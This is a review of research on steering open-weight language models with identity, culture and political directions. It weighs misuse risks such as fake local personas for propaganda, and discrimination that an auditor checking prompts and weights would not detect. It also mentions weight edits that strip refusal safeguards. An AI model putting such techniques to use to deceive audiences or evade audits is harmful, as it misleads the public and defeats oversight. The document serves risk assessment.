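# Misuse Potential of Identity and Culture Directions in Open-Weight Language Models

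## What a direction inside a language model is, and what open weights allow

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It turns a passage into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The model's parameters, or weights, are the values that determine what each layer does. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

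Researchers have found that countries, cultural values, political positions and demographic groups often correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a model computes as it reads. Adding such a direction to those numbers changes what the model writes, without retraining. Much of this work has a benign aim, such as a chatbot that answers a question in Turkish with names and cities familiar in Turkey. But a propagandist might want the same local detail, and a lender could use a direction for race or gender to bias decisions about loan applicants. It is an open question whether directions give such people anything they could not get from a typed instruction or ordinary retraining.

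### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to each list, and what it adds depends on the lists of that token and all the tokens before it. The list at a given layer is the activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

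probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. The idea that concepts correspond to directions owes much to 2013 work on word vectors, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. In those vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding one "male to female" vector to "man" or "king" gave roughly the vector for its female counterpart. The pattern was less consistent beyond this most famous example. A popular set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30 percent on a larger one.

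The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to the activations of modern models. Several models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, so the strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. The weak form is that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test was not one of the "some". They want each claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a set of test data.

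A model can have a clean direction for a different concept from the one researchers first look for. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello, simple classifiers that looked for black or white pieces in the activations were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. When researchers looked for "my piece" or "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99 percent. Frequency in training text also seems to matter. Models tend to represent the link between a country and its capital in a simple linear form, but not the link between a company and its chief executive, and the difference tracks how often the pairs occur together in that text. If cultures behave likewise, it should be easier to steer a model towards a much-discussed country than towards one that rarely appears in the training text.

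Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a model's activations containing information and the model using it. A classifier that can read "Turkish" off an activation shows that the information is present, but not that the later layers use it to produce an answer. To test that, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Only evidence from this kind of test matters for misuse, since a direction that someone can read but not use to change the output helps them monitor a model but not control it.

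A single activation extends along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation might extend along directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". Many of these directions are not at right angles to one another, so pushing an activation along one can also move it along others.

### Estimating a direction and steering with it

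The commonest way to find a direction needs two sets of text that differ in the concept of interest. A researcher runs set A, which has the concept, and set B, which lacks it, through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

To steer, the researcher multiplies v by a number α, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activation h while the model is generating text:

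h' = h + αv

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) built country directions by taking a model's average activations on prompts that contained a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracting its average activations on the same prompts without it. For example, using two numbers in place of thousands, if the activations average (3, 1) with the sentence and (1, 2) without it, the direction is v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

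Suppose a new prompt that does not mention Turkey has the activation h = (1, 1). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 0.5). Let the first coordinate be the score of the local answer, say a Turkish first name, and let a rival American name have a fixed score of 1.5. Before steering, the local answer has probability e^1 / (e^1 + e^1.5), or about 0.38. After steering, it has probability e^2 / (e^2 + e^1.5), or about 0.62, so the Turkish name is now the more likely of the two. A negative strength lowers the probability instead. With α = −0.5, the steered activation is (0, 1.5), and the local answer's probability falls to about 0.18.

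The toy example also shows how steering can go wrong. At α = 2 the activation becomes (5, −1), and the local answer has a probability of 0.97. But (5, −1) is far from the average of either set of prompts, and a real model in such a state may produce repetitive or broken text. The second coordinate has also moved, from 1 to −1, although it plays no part in the choice of name. This happens because subtracting averages captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the second coordinate happened to track formality, the steered text would change in tone as well as nationality.

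Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, explain why averages are used. They consider pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and look for the single vector v that, added to each "without" activation, lands closest to its partner's activation. If closeness means the average squared distance, the best v is the mean of the differences between partners, for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest average squared distance from them. Because the texts are paired, this equals mean(A) − mean(B).

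Im and Li then compared this estimate with three others on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, steering with the mean difference produced the target answer 90 percent of the time. The rate was 82 percent for a vector taken from a trained classifier, and 68 and 62 percent for two methods that follow the direction of greatest variation. The margin was much smaller for wealth-seeking, with 62 percent for the mean difference and 54 to 56 percent for the other methods.

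The theorem is about averages, and individual prompts can behave differently. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier work, which found that vectors effective on some inputs may fail, weaken or reverse on others. Vectors are also specific to a model, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes, so someone who switches to a newer model generally has to estimate them again. Estimating them is not a heavy burden in itself, since the experiments in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 50 positive and 50 negative synthetic samples per vector.

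### Sparse autoencoders

A second way to find directions doesn't require choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, or features, while using only a few of them at a time. In symbols, h ≈ b + Dz, where h is the activations, the columns of D are the features, b is a constant, and z is a list of weights on the features, nearly all zero. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries of this kind for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. For one model, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each dictionary holds about 64,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 may be active for any one token. Because so few are active, each tends to have a meaning that a person can put into words. When a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, the team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text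 and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. Activating another feature shifted a modern Chinese story towards the classical literary style.

Public dictionaries also exist for models in the Llama and Gemma families (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), so a user of those models can search for a ready-made feature instead of collecting contrasting texts. The features' labels may be wrong, however. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis that needs testing on new examples. It also reports that some popular measures of interpretability gave similar scores to dictionaries for trained models and dictionaries for randomized models that had learned nothing. Dictionaries also don't necessarily steer a model better than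 simpler methods. On a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, plain differences of means scored 84.5 and differences computed through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods ran at different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but the simpler method seems the stronger option for someone who already knows which concept to push.

### Four ways to change what a model writes

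Steering is an alternative to older methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the three by what they modify. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. A fourth method, direct weight editing, calculates changes to the weights without further training on examples.

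| Method | What changes | Access it requires | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that goes in | Any chat window or programming interface | Delete the instruction |
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | The weights, or a provider willing to offer steering | Stop adding the vector |
| Editing weights | Chosen parameters, by direct calculation | The weights | Reload the original file |
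| Fine-tuning | Parameters, by training on examples | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Reload the original file |

Prompts are sensitive to wording and to the order of examples. Fine-tuning takes more computation and can damage abilities the model already had. Steering is easy to switch on and off or adjust, but Ostermann and colleagues warn of side effects on unrelated behaviour and poorly understood interactions with safety training. Weight edits last, and whoever makes them can share the altered model. Their best-known use is to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

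Of these methods, steering and weight editing depend most on open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces and services for fine-tuning a hosted model, to downloadable weights. An ordinary customer of a hosted model receives text and never sees an activation. Some closed models can be fine-tuned through their provider, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found this more restrictive and more costly than working on the weights directly.

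*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer who has released weights can no longer see what people do with them, cut off an abuser or recall the files. This applies to all four methods, since the developer can't see someone who only prompts a downloaded model any more than someone who steers it. Users give up some quality in exchange for this privacy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

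People can use a modified model without having the skill to modify it themselves. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of user, from ordinary people who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's, and argue that the levels interact. A capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to run. A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, so it could spread in the same way among people with software to apply it.

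### From a working direction to harm

Kapoor and colleagues argued that the right measure of danger is marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, and found that most earlier studies had not measured marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls the marginal risk of open models unclear, and Tse and colleagues criticize most evaluations for lacking a systematic comparison with existing tools.

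The argument that identity and culture directions could be used to cause harm has four steps, and evidence for one does little to establish the next. First, the direction must control the output, meaning that using it changes the model's answers to new prompts in the intended way without ruining the rest of the text. An accurate classifier is not enough to show this, and neither is a model that merely names the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that if researchers add a vector for "bread" in a late layer, it is no surprise that the model can say "bread". A propagandist needs more than the name of the target country; they need an argument that a reader there would find natural.

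Steering with a direction then has to be easier than other ways of controlling the model, or better in some respect. The obvious alternative is a sentence in the prompt, and in tests by Veselovsky and colleagues the vector recovered only part of the effect of stating the country outright. Steering can still have other advantages. Ostermann and colleagues point out that it leaves the weights unchanged and can vary from moment to moment, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an output. A lender who wanted to hide discrimination might value that more than a slightly stronger effect, because an auditor who read the prompts and checked the model file against the published original would find nothing wrong with either.

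The risk attributed to steering depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with prompting the same downloaded model isolates what steering adds. If the comparison is with prompting a closed, monitored model, the result also includes the effects of everything else that open weights allow, such as privacy and the removal of safeguards. It could then show considerable added risk from open weights even if steering contributed almost none.

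Next, the output has to hurt someone. Text that sounds Turkish does harm only if it deceives Turkish readers or changes their opinions. Similarly, a shifted score on a test résumé hurts no one until an employer acts on a score like it. Laboratory studies of steering usually measure only the model's answer, so evidence about effects on readers and applicants has to come from other sources.

Finally, real actors have to adopt the method. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) divides an AI-assisted influence operation (an organised, usually covert effort to change what a public believes) into building a model, gaining access to it, spreading the content and changing beliefs. It also notes that influence operations can succeed without AI. Steering affects how text is produced, so it changes little if an operation's main difficulty is getting people to read its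 posts.

Evaluators need to track both the total risk and what steering adds to it. Small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, even if each looks acceptable alone. An evaluator who always compares a new method with last year's tools will miss this accumulation. Measuring steering's own contribution is still necessary, because a defence aimed at steering will achieve little if the same actor can get the same text with a prompt.

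## Directions for countries and cultural values

Researchers usually look for country directions to fix a practical fault. A chatbot that answers in Turkish or Bengali often gives the answer an American would expect. In an example from Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answers "green" when the question mentions Japan, where most pumpkins are green, so the model contains the local fact but does not give it by default.

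### Explicit and implicit localization

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the fault with almost 12,000 two-option questions. Some asked which of two first names was more likely to be the user's, or in which of two cities the user probably lived. Others covered food, customs and laws. One option was American and the other came from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Each question appeared in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence that named the user's country. The explicit–implicit localization gap compares two of these conditions:

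gap = P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | local-language question, no country stated)

The gap was 35 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and 37 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Larger versions did better, with gaps of 22 points for Gemma at 27 billion parameters and 20 points for Llama at 70 billion. The widest gap, 68 points, was for Aya, a small model built for many languages, on Bengali questions.

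When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" in front of a question, the gap shrank sharply in every model and language. A propagandist who wants Turkish names and places can therefore get many of them by typing one word.

Some training methods widen the gap. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested four techniques that make a model's representations of different languages more similar, so that a fact learned in English is also available in Korean or Greek. All four raised average accuracy on academic questions that have the same answer everywhere, but lowered it on questions whose answer depends on the place, such as the local emergency telephone number. The technique with the largest loss on local questions, 3.4 points, gained only 1.9 points on universal ones.

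### Where a country direction acts and how far it carries

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find the layers of Gemma 2 responsible for local answers. They took the last token's activation at one layer from a source prompt that stated the country and pasted it into a run on a target prompt that did not. The source prompt labelled its options A and B, and the target prompt labelled them 1 and 2. If the model then answered with the number of the local name, the pasted activation had carried over a preference for local answers. If the model answered with a letter, the activation had carried over only the source prompt's finished answer.

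Pasting into the early layers had little effect, because later layers rewrote the pasted material from the target prompt. Pasting into the last layers made the model repeat the source's letter. Local answers with the right numbers were most common when the paste was between these extremes, in the second half of the network. When the source prompt conveyed the country only through its language, the peak was lower but in the same layers. This suggests that naming a country and writing in its language act through a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues found a compatible pattern in a newer 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where steering improved universal facts most in the middle layers and local answers most in deeper ones.

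Veselovsky and colleagues then added country vectors while Gemma 2 answered questions in the local language. The questions had two answer options, one of them American. A vector might raise the share of local answers only because it encodes "not American", so they also ran a version with five options, one from each culture. The table gives the percentage of local answers.

| Country | Two options: no country stated | Steered | Country stated | Five options: no country stated | Steered | Country stated |
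|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 88.3 | 41.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 89.5 | 23.3 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 52.6 | 84.1 |

Steering with the vectors makes local answers more common even in the harder test, where three of the wrong options are also non-American. In this five-option test, steering for Bangladesh achieved about two thirds of the gain that comes from stating the country, compared with about two fifths for Russia and Turkey and an eighth for France.

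The vectors also work outside the material used to build them. A vector built only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers from 43 to 67 percent on questions about cities, but only from 75 to 77 percent on questions about customs from an existing benchmark. Vectors built from English prompts worked on prompts in other languages. This would save effort for anyone localizing many kinds of text, since one vector per country might work for all of them.

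However, part of what transfers is not specific to the country. Veselovsky and colleagues left out one country at a time, averaged the vectors of all the others, and applied the average to the country left out. On the two-option questions for Turkey, the average raised local answers almost as much as the Turkish vector did. On the five-option questions for Russia, it did slightly better than the Russian vector (56.5 against 54.2 percent). This average contains no Russian data, so it cannot add Russian content. It seems to push the model to answer for whatever place the language of the prompt suggests, using knowledge already in the model.

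### Selecting features with a country label

Researchers can also build country vectors from sparse-autoencoder features. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the features that most help to tell countries apart.

Khanuja and colleagues began with 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly 200 for each. About half came from an existing collection of cultural facts, in which every statement names its country. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, under instructions to choose little-known customs and leave out the country's name. When they used only the existing collection on a small Gemma model, 14 percent of the features they selected came from the first layer, where features mostly respond to particular words. Adding the statements without country names reduced that share to 0.2 percent.

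For each statement, they recorded the highest activation that each feature reached, and then computed the mutual information between the feature's activation A and the country label C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

The sum runs over every activation level a and country c. Mutual information is zero if knowing the activation does not help to guess the country, and it is higher the more the activation helps. Khanuja and colleagues ranked all features by mutual information and kept the highest-ranked ones.

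They illustrate the method with nine invented statements, three each about Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and four features, for rice, baseball, tea and breakfast. The rice feature is active for two of the three Japanese statements and for no others. If each feature is either on or off and the logarithm has base 2, the mutual information between the rice feature and the country is 0.46 bits. Baseball, active for two American statements, also gets 0.46. Tea is active for one Japanese and two British statements and gets 0.31. Breakfast is active once in each country, so it gets zero and is dropped.

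The average activations of the remaining features form a profile of each country. In the order rice, baseball, tea, the profiles are (4.67, 0, 1.67) for Japan, (0, 4.33, 0) for the United States and (0, 0, 5.00) for the United Kingdom. The steering direction for Japan is its own profile minus the average of the other two:

(4.67, 0, 1.67) − (0, 2.17, 2.50) = (4.67, −2.17, −0.83)

The researchers use the autoencoder's dictionary to turn these feature weights into a vector, which they add to the model's activations. Tea has a negative weight for Japan, even though it appears in the Japanese statements, because it is more prominent in the British ones. The method therefore favours what distinguishes a country over what is common there. That may help to explain why text steered in this way contains rarer references and some of it reads like a caricature.

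The features also reflect how the training text portrays each country. The most distinctive features for France and Italy were about food and national culture, while those for Russia were about sanctions and international relations. Someone who steered a model towards Russia to imitate a Russian blogger could therefore get text that resembles what foreigners write about Russia.

### Steered stories and prompted stories

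To test the vectors on longer text, Khanuja and colleagues reused 24 writing prompts from Veselovsky and colleagues, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. Without any cue, 33 percent of responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were closest to the American profile and 27 percent were closest to the British profile. Two AI judges then compared steered responses with responses to a prompt that included "I am from" and the country's name.

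Steering won 48 percent of the comparisons on cultural faithfulness and lost 24 percent, and the rest were ties. On rarity, which means how little known the cultural references are, it won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. Combining steering with the country prompt beat the prompt alone in 55 percent of comparisons on faithfulness and 59 percent on rarity. The advantage was smaller in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where steering won 37 percent of the rarity comparisons and lost 29 percent.

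These results seem to contradict the multiple-choice experiments, in which stating the country beat steering for every country. This is probably because the tests measure different things. To pick Istanbul over Chicago, a model only has to identify the country, which the prompt can name directly. In the experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, stating the country produced the local answer on every city question. A story about a kite can score well for the amount and obscurity of its local detail, and the country's name alone is less helpful for producing that detail.

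The results for individual countries fit this explanation. Each country had 25 comparisons on faithfulness. Steering won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand. It won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, won 5 and lost 10 for Israel, and won 10 and lost 10 for Russia. When the prompt also named the country, steering came out ahead for all of them, with 13 wins to 5 losses for Egypt, 9 to 6 for Israel and 11 to 8 for Russia. For countries like these three, a vector can therefore add to a prompt but not replace it. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that these vectors hold relevant cultural content but don't identify the country by themselves. They leave the cause open. One clue is that the most distinctive late-layer feature they list for Egypt, a feature for Islam, is also on their list for Turkey.

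The margin may also be somewhat inflated. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered text was fluent and scored higher on culture than the prompted text. If they used the same prompts for this choice and for the final comparison, the comparison was biased in favour of steering.

Steering might also produce less stereotyped text than a prompt does. Veselovsky and colleagues generated 30 responses to each writing prompt and found that stating the country made the responses more similar to one another and, according to GPT-4o as judge, more stereotyped. Steered responses were almost as varied as those generated without any cue about the country. Variety would matter to someone who runs many fake accounts, because similar posts are easier for readers and platforms to link.

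Compared with stating the country, steering lowered the stereotype score from 0.40 to 0.16 for American text, from 0.22 to 0.10 for Turkish and from 0.16 to 0.09 for Russian. It made almost no difference for Bengali and raised the score from 0.19 to 0.27 for French. With margins of error of up to 0.10 on each figure, only the American difference is clear. Faithfulness fell in Turkish and rose in every other language, but only the Bengali rise, from 0.18 to 0.46, is clear. No language showed a clear improvement on both measures.

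### Values that move together

A persuader may care more about what people believe is right than about local names and dishes, which are only part of a culture. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to steer values directly. They used the World Values Survey, a questionnaire given to people in many countries, and the two axes political scientists often use to summarize it. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and includes religion, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and includes trust in strangers, happiness, acceptance of homosexuality and willingness to sign petitions.

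Models often avoid direct survey questions. When Dang and colleagues gave a small Llama model such questions along with a detailed national persona, it refused 30 percent of them. The researchers therefore used Google's Gemini to help write dilemmas. In one, a company plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each option instead of having it write an answer. They computed the steering vectors from half of the 600 dilemmas, by averaging the difference between activations for opposite choices, and tested them on the other half. Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam served only as target positions on the map formed by the two axes, and the vectors themselves contained no information about any country.

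In all three models they tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, a push along one axis also moved the model along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

A ratio of zero would mean that a push along the intended axis caused no unintended movement. With steering alone, the ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so a one-unit push along the intended axis typically caused roughly three quarters of a unit of unintended movement. Adding a persona prompt lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53 but hardly changed the other two. Workplace dilemmas had some of the highest ratios, between 0.73 and 0.89.

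The two directions in the model are evidently not at right angles. If v is the vector for secular values and w is the direction that shifts the model's answers towards self-expression, adding αv also changes the model's position on self-expression by roughly α(w · v).

It is less certain why the directions aren't at right angles. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are correlated among people too. Across countries the correlation is 0.474, which means that a country one standard deviation above average on one axis is, on average, about half a standard deviation above average on the other. A model trained on human writing could have learned this correlation. The choice of questions may also contribute, since people who accept abortion often accept homosexuality, but the two attitudes count towards different axes. The models' ratios aren't in the same units as the correlation, but they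 hint that the axes are more closely linked in the models than across countries.

Entanglement between values would limit how precisely a propagandist could steer a model. If the intended audience were devout but politically active, for example, a push towards traditional values would make the model's answers more religious but probably also less favourable to signing petitions. Using prompts instead would not remove the difficulty, since Dang and colleagues observed the same coupling with prompts.

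Combining steering with prompting brought models closer to a country's survey position than prompting alone did. Before any intervention, Gemma was 3.66 units from India on the map. A prompt with a detailed profile drawn from Indian survey answers reduced the distance to 2.55, and the prompt and vector together reduced it to 0.75. Llama moved much less, from 2.45 to 1.86 with both. Just telling a model that it was a person living in the target country made a significant difference in one of 12 combinations of model and country. However, Dang and colleagues had tuned the steering strength to each country's survey position, and a prompt has no comparable setting. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge, from 61 to 53 percent in the worst case.

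### One fixed direction per country

A test against a much larger body of human judgments gave a less favourable picture of steering. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom an autonomous car should spare in a crash. They gave models 310 such dilemmas for each of 20 countries, in the country's own language. Six numbers summarize the answers, such as how often the model spares the young over the old or the larger group over the smaller. If m is the model's list of six numbers and h is the list for people in that country, the misalignment score is the distance between them:

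misalignment = √[Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Dao-Sy and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, which needs no access to activations. It gives the model each dilemma under four persona prompts (three age groups and a national average) and shifts the model's answer towards the panel's view. One of the controls was a single steering vector for each country, built from pairs of prompts that told the model to answer as someone from the country with a typical value, or as someone with the opposite value. The table gives average misalignment for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters.

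| Method | Misalignment (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.454 |
| One prompt describing the country's survey answers | 0.452 |
| Constant shift in the scores of the two options | 0.439 |
| One fixed steering direction per country | 0.430 |
| Average of runs with random parts of the network switched off | 0.403 |
| Average over six persona prompts | 0.364 |
| Method of Dao-Sy and colleagues | 0.346 |

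Steering with the country direction reduced misalignment by 5 percent, while averaging over six persona prompts reduced it by 20 percent. Switching off random parts of the network, which uses no information about the country, reduced it by 11 percent. This can help because a model that spares one side nearly every time is far from any population with mixed views, so almost anything that makes its choices less extreme brings it closer. The small gain from steering could have the same cause.

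When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their method the survey profile of a randomly chosen wrong country, misalignment rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.395 to 0.412 in a 14-billion-parameter version. They also found that the adjusted answers for each country were no closer to that country's human preferences than to those of a different country picked at random. A lower misalignment score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model has taken on the morals of a particular nation.

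The steering control was also fairly weak. It applied vectors at a single layer with one fixed strength, whereas Khanuja and colleagues applied theirs at many layers and adjusted the strength for each country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve the control. The comparison with the steering control shows that a simple country direction is a poor way to match six moral preferences at once, because the same adjustment must serve for all of them, but it does not establish how well the best direction would do.

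### Country as a proxy for culture

All four groups use countries as proxies for cultures and acknowledge that this is crude. Veselovsky and colleagues also use languages as proxies for countries, so Bengali represents Bangladesh even though millions of Indians speak it. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that national averages hide regional, migrant, indigenous, religious and political differences. Their panel includes four American personas meant to capture disagreement within the country, but these differ in age and share eight of their ten value descriptions.

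Survey averages can also produce a persona that locals would not recognize. The Danish persona that Dang and colleagues wrote from survey data is "Not very happy", although Denmark regularly ranks among the happiest countries. The Mexican persona is "Not at all happy". A reversed answer scale would explain both. A Danish researcher would probably notice such a mistake, but a foreign operator using the same data might not.

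This coarseness matters for misuse because propaganda often targets a group smaller than a nation, such as a diaspora or a religious minority. A vector for the whole country would miss much of what distinguishes such a group. But Khanuja and colleagues say the method would also work for regions, communities or linguistic groups, given labelled statements about them, and they needed only about 200 statements for each country. They did not test it on smaller groups, which the model may know much less about.

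### Whether steering makes a false persona more convincing

Two of the groups warn about misuse. Khanuja and colleagues write that adversaries could manipulate features to produce misinformation or offensive text, and that too much steering could produce caricatures. Dang and colleagues call activation steering dual-use, because a vector that moves a model towards a population's values can also move it away from them, or make a minority view dominate its output. Neither group tested these possibilities.

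The results on stereotypes and rarity are the first reason for concern, because clichés can expose a foreign impostor. A fake Turkish account that keeps mentioning baklava may look suspicious to people in Turkey, while one that casually mentions something only locals know may earn their trust. Steering could make a false persona harder to recognize if it replaces familiar clichés with less familiar detail and keeps the posts varied.

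But the AI judges scored how well a text represented a culture, not whether it could pass as the work of a local, and the sample outputs suggest that more cultural references earned higher marks. When Khanuja and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to describe a sunset with no cultural cue, it wrote about lavender clouds and damp earth and scored 1 out of 10 for faithfulness to Thai culture. Steered towards Thailand, it wrote about smoke from offerings and chanting processions and scored 7. Yet a Thai person describing a sunset may well write about the clouds. A steered review of an imaginary Indian gadget praised a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma, which an Indian reader might take for a foreigner's parody. It scored 7, the same as a far more ordinary review of a tea maker, and it scored higher on rarity, 6 against 2.

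Steered text also contains errors that a local would notice. Veselovsky and colleagues asked in English for a traditional dance and applied each country's vector in turn. The Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India. When they asked for a local recipe, the Turkish vector produced a Syrian dip, and the Russian vector produced borscht that the model called Ukrainian. A Russian nationalist persona that presented borscht as Ukrainian would be unconvincing to its intended audience. The French and American examples were correct, which fits a pattern of vectors steering the model to the right region but not always the right country. Naming the country as well might prevent many of these errors.

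Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive a reader. The writing prompts asked for stories, recipes, poems and jokes, not political posts or fake news reports. Only one of the four studies surveyed members of a target population. Dang and colleagues recruited 65 Vietnamese respondents, who answered survey questions and matching dilemmas but saw no steered text. Even this simpler check gave mixed results. Answers to the two kinds of question were significantly related on six of ten topics, and on one of those six, trust in other people, the relation was opposite to the one expected. Veselovsky and colleagues call for a study with people from the cultures concerned.

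Such a study could mix posts by real residents with posts from a prompted model and a steered one, and ask people from the country which authors were foreign. It would need a better prompt than those used in earlier comparisons with steering. The story experiments compared the vector with a single-sentence prompt such as "I live in Turkey". An operator whose first drafts sounded like tourist marketing would probably ask the model for an ordinary local voice without clichés before trying to steer it.

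## Directions for political identity

Researchers looking for a political direction have an advantage over those looking for a cultural one, because public records show where many politicians stand. Political scientists use the voting record of each member of the US Congress to calculate a score called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used these scores to show that the American left–right axis corresponds to directions in a model's activations.

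Kim and colleagues asked three open-weight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each of 552 politicians. As the model read each request, they recorded the output of every attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a score based on the politician's votes from the head's output. They then tested the formulas on politicians left out of the fitting. For the best heads, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Non-linear formulas did no better overall. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

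A model could have achieved this by memorizing the reputations of well-known politicians. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same formulas, without refitting them, to requests for a statement from each of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with politically mixed panels' ratings of the outlets' slant at between 0.72 and 0.80. The formulas seem to capture something more general than congressional votes, although the model could also have memorized the political reputations of outlets such as Fox News.

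Steering a model with a political direction could have three different effects. It could change the model's answers to a political questionnaire, make the model write fluent text that favours one side, or make it write text that people on that side accept as coming from one of their own. A fake partisan account needs the third effect, but achieving one effect doesn't guarantee the next.

### Locating the partisan direction

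Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used politicians' tweets instead of their votes. The dataset contained 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. Tam gave Meta's Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. The model answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time. Some tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", give no clue to the author's party.

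Tam then recorded the activation at the last token of each tweet in all 32 layers and trained one classifier per layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Tam evaluated the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. In the first layer, the AUC was barely above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. It passed 0.92 shortly before the middle of the network and peaked at 0.945. For steering, Tam chose a layer slightly past the middle, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for the change to affect the text. The classifier at that layer had an AUC of 0.935 on tweets it had not been trained on, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

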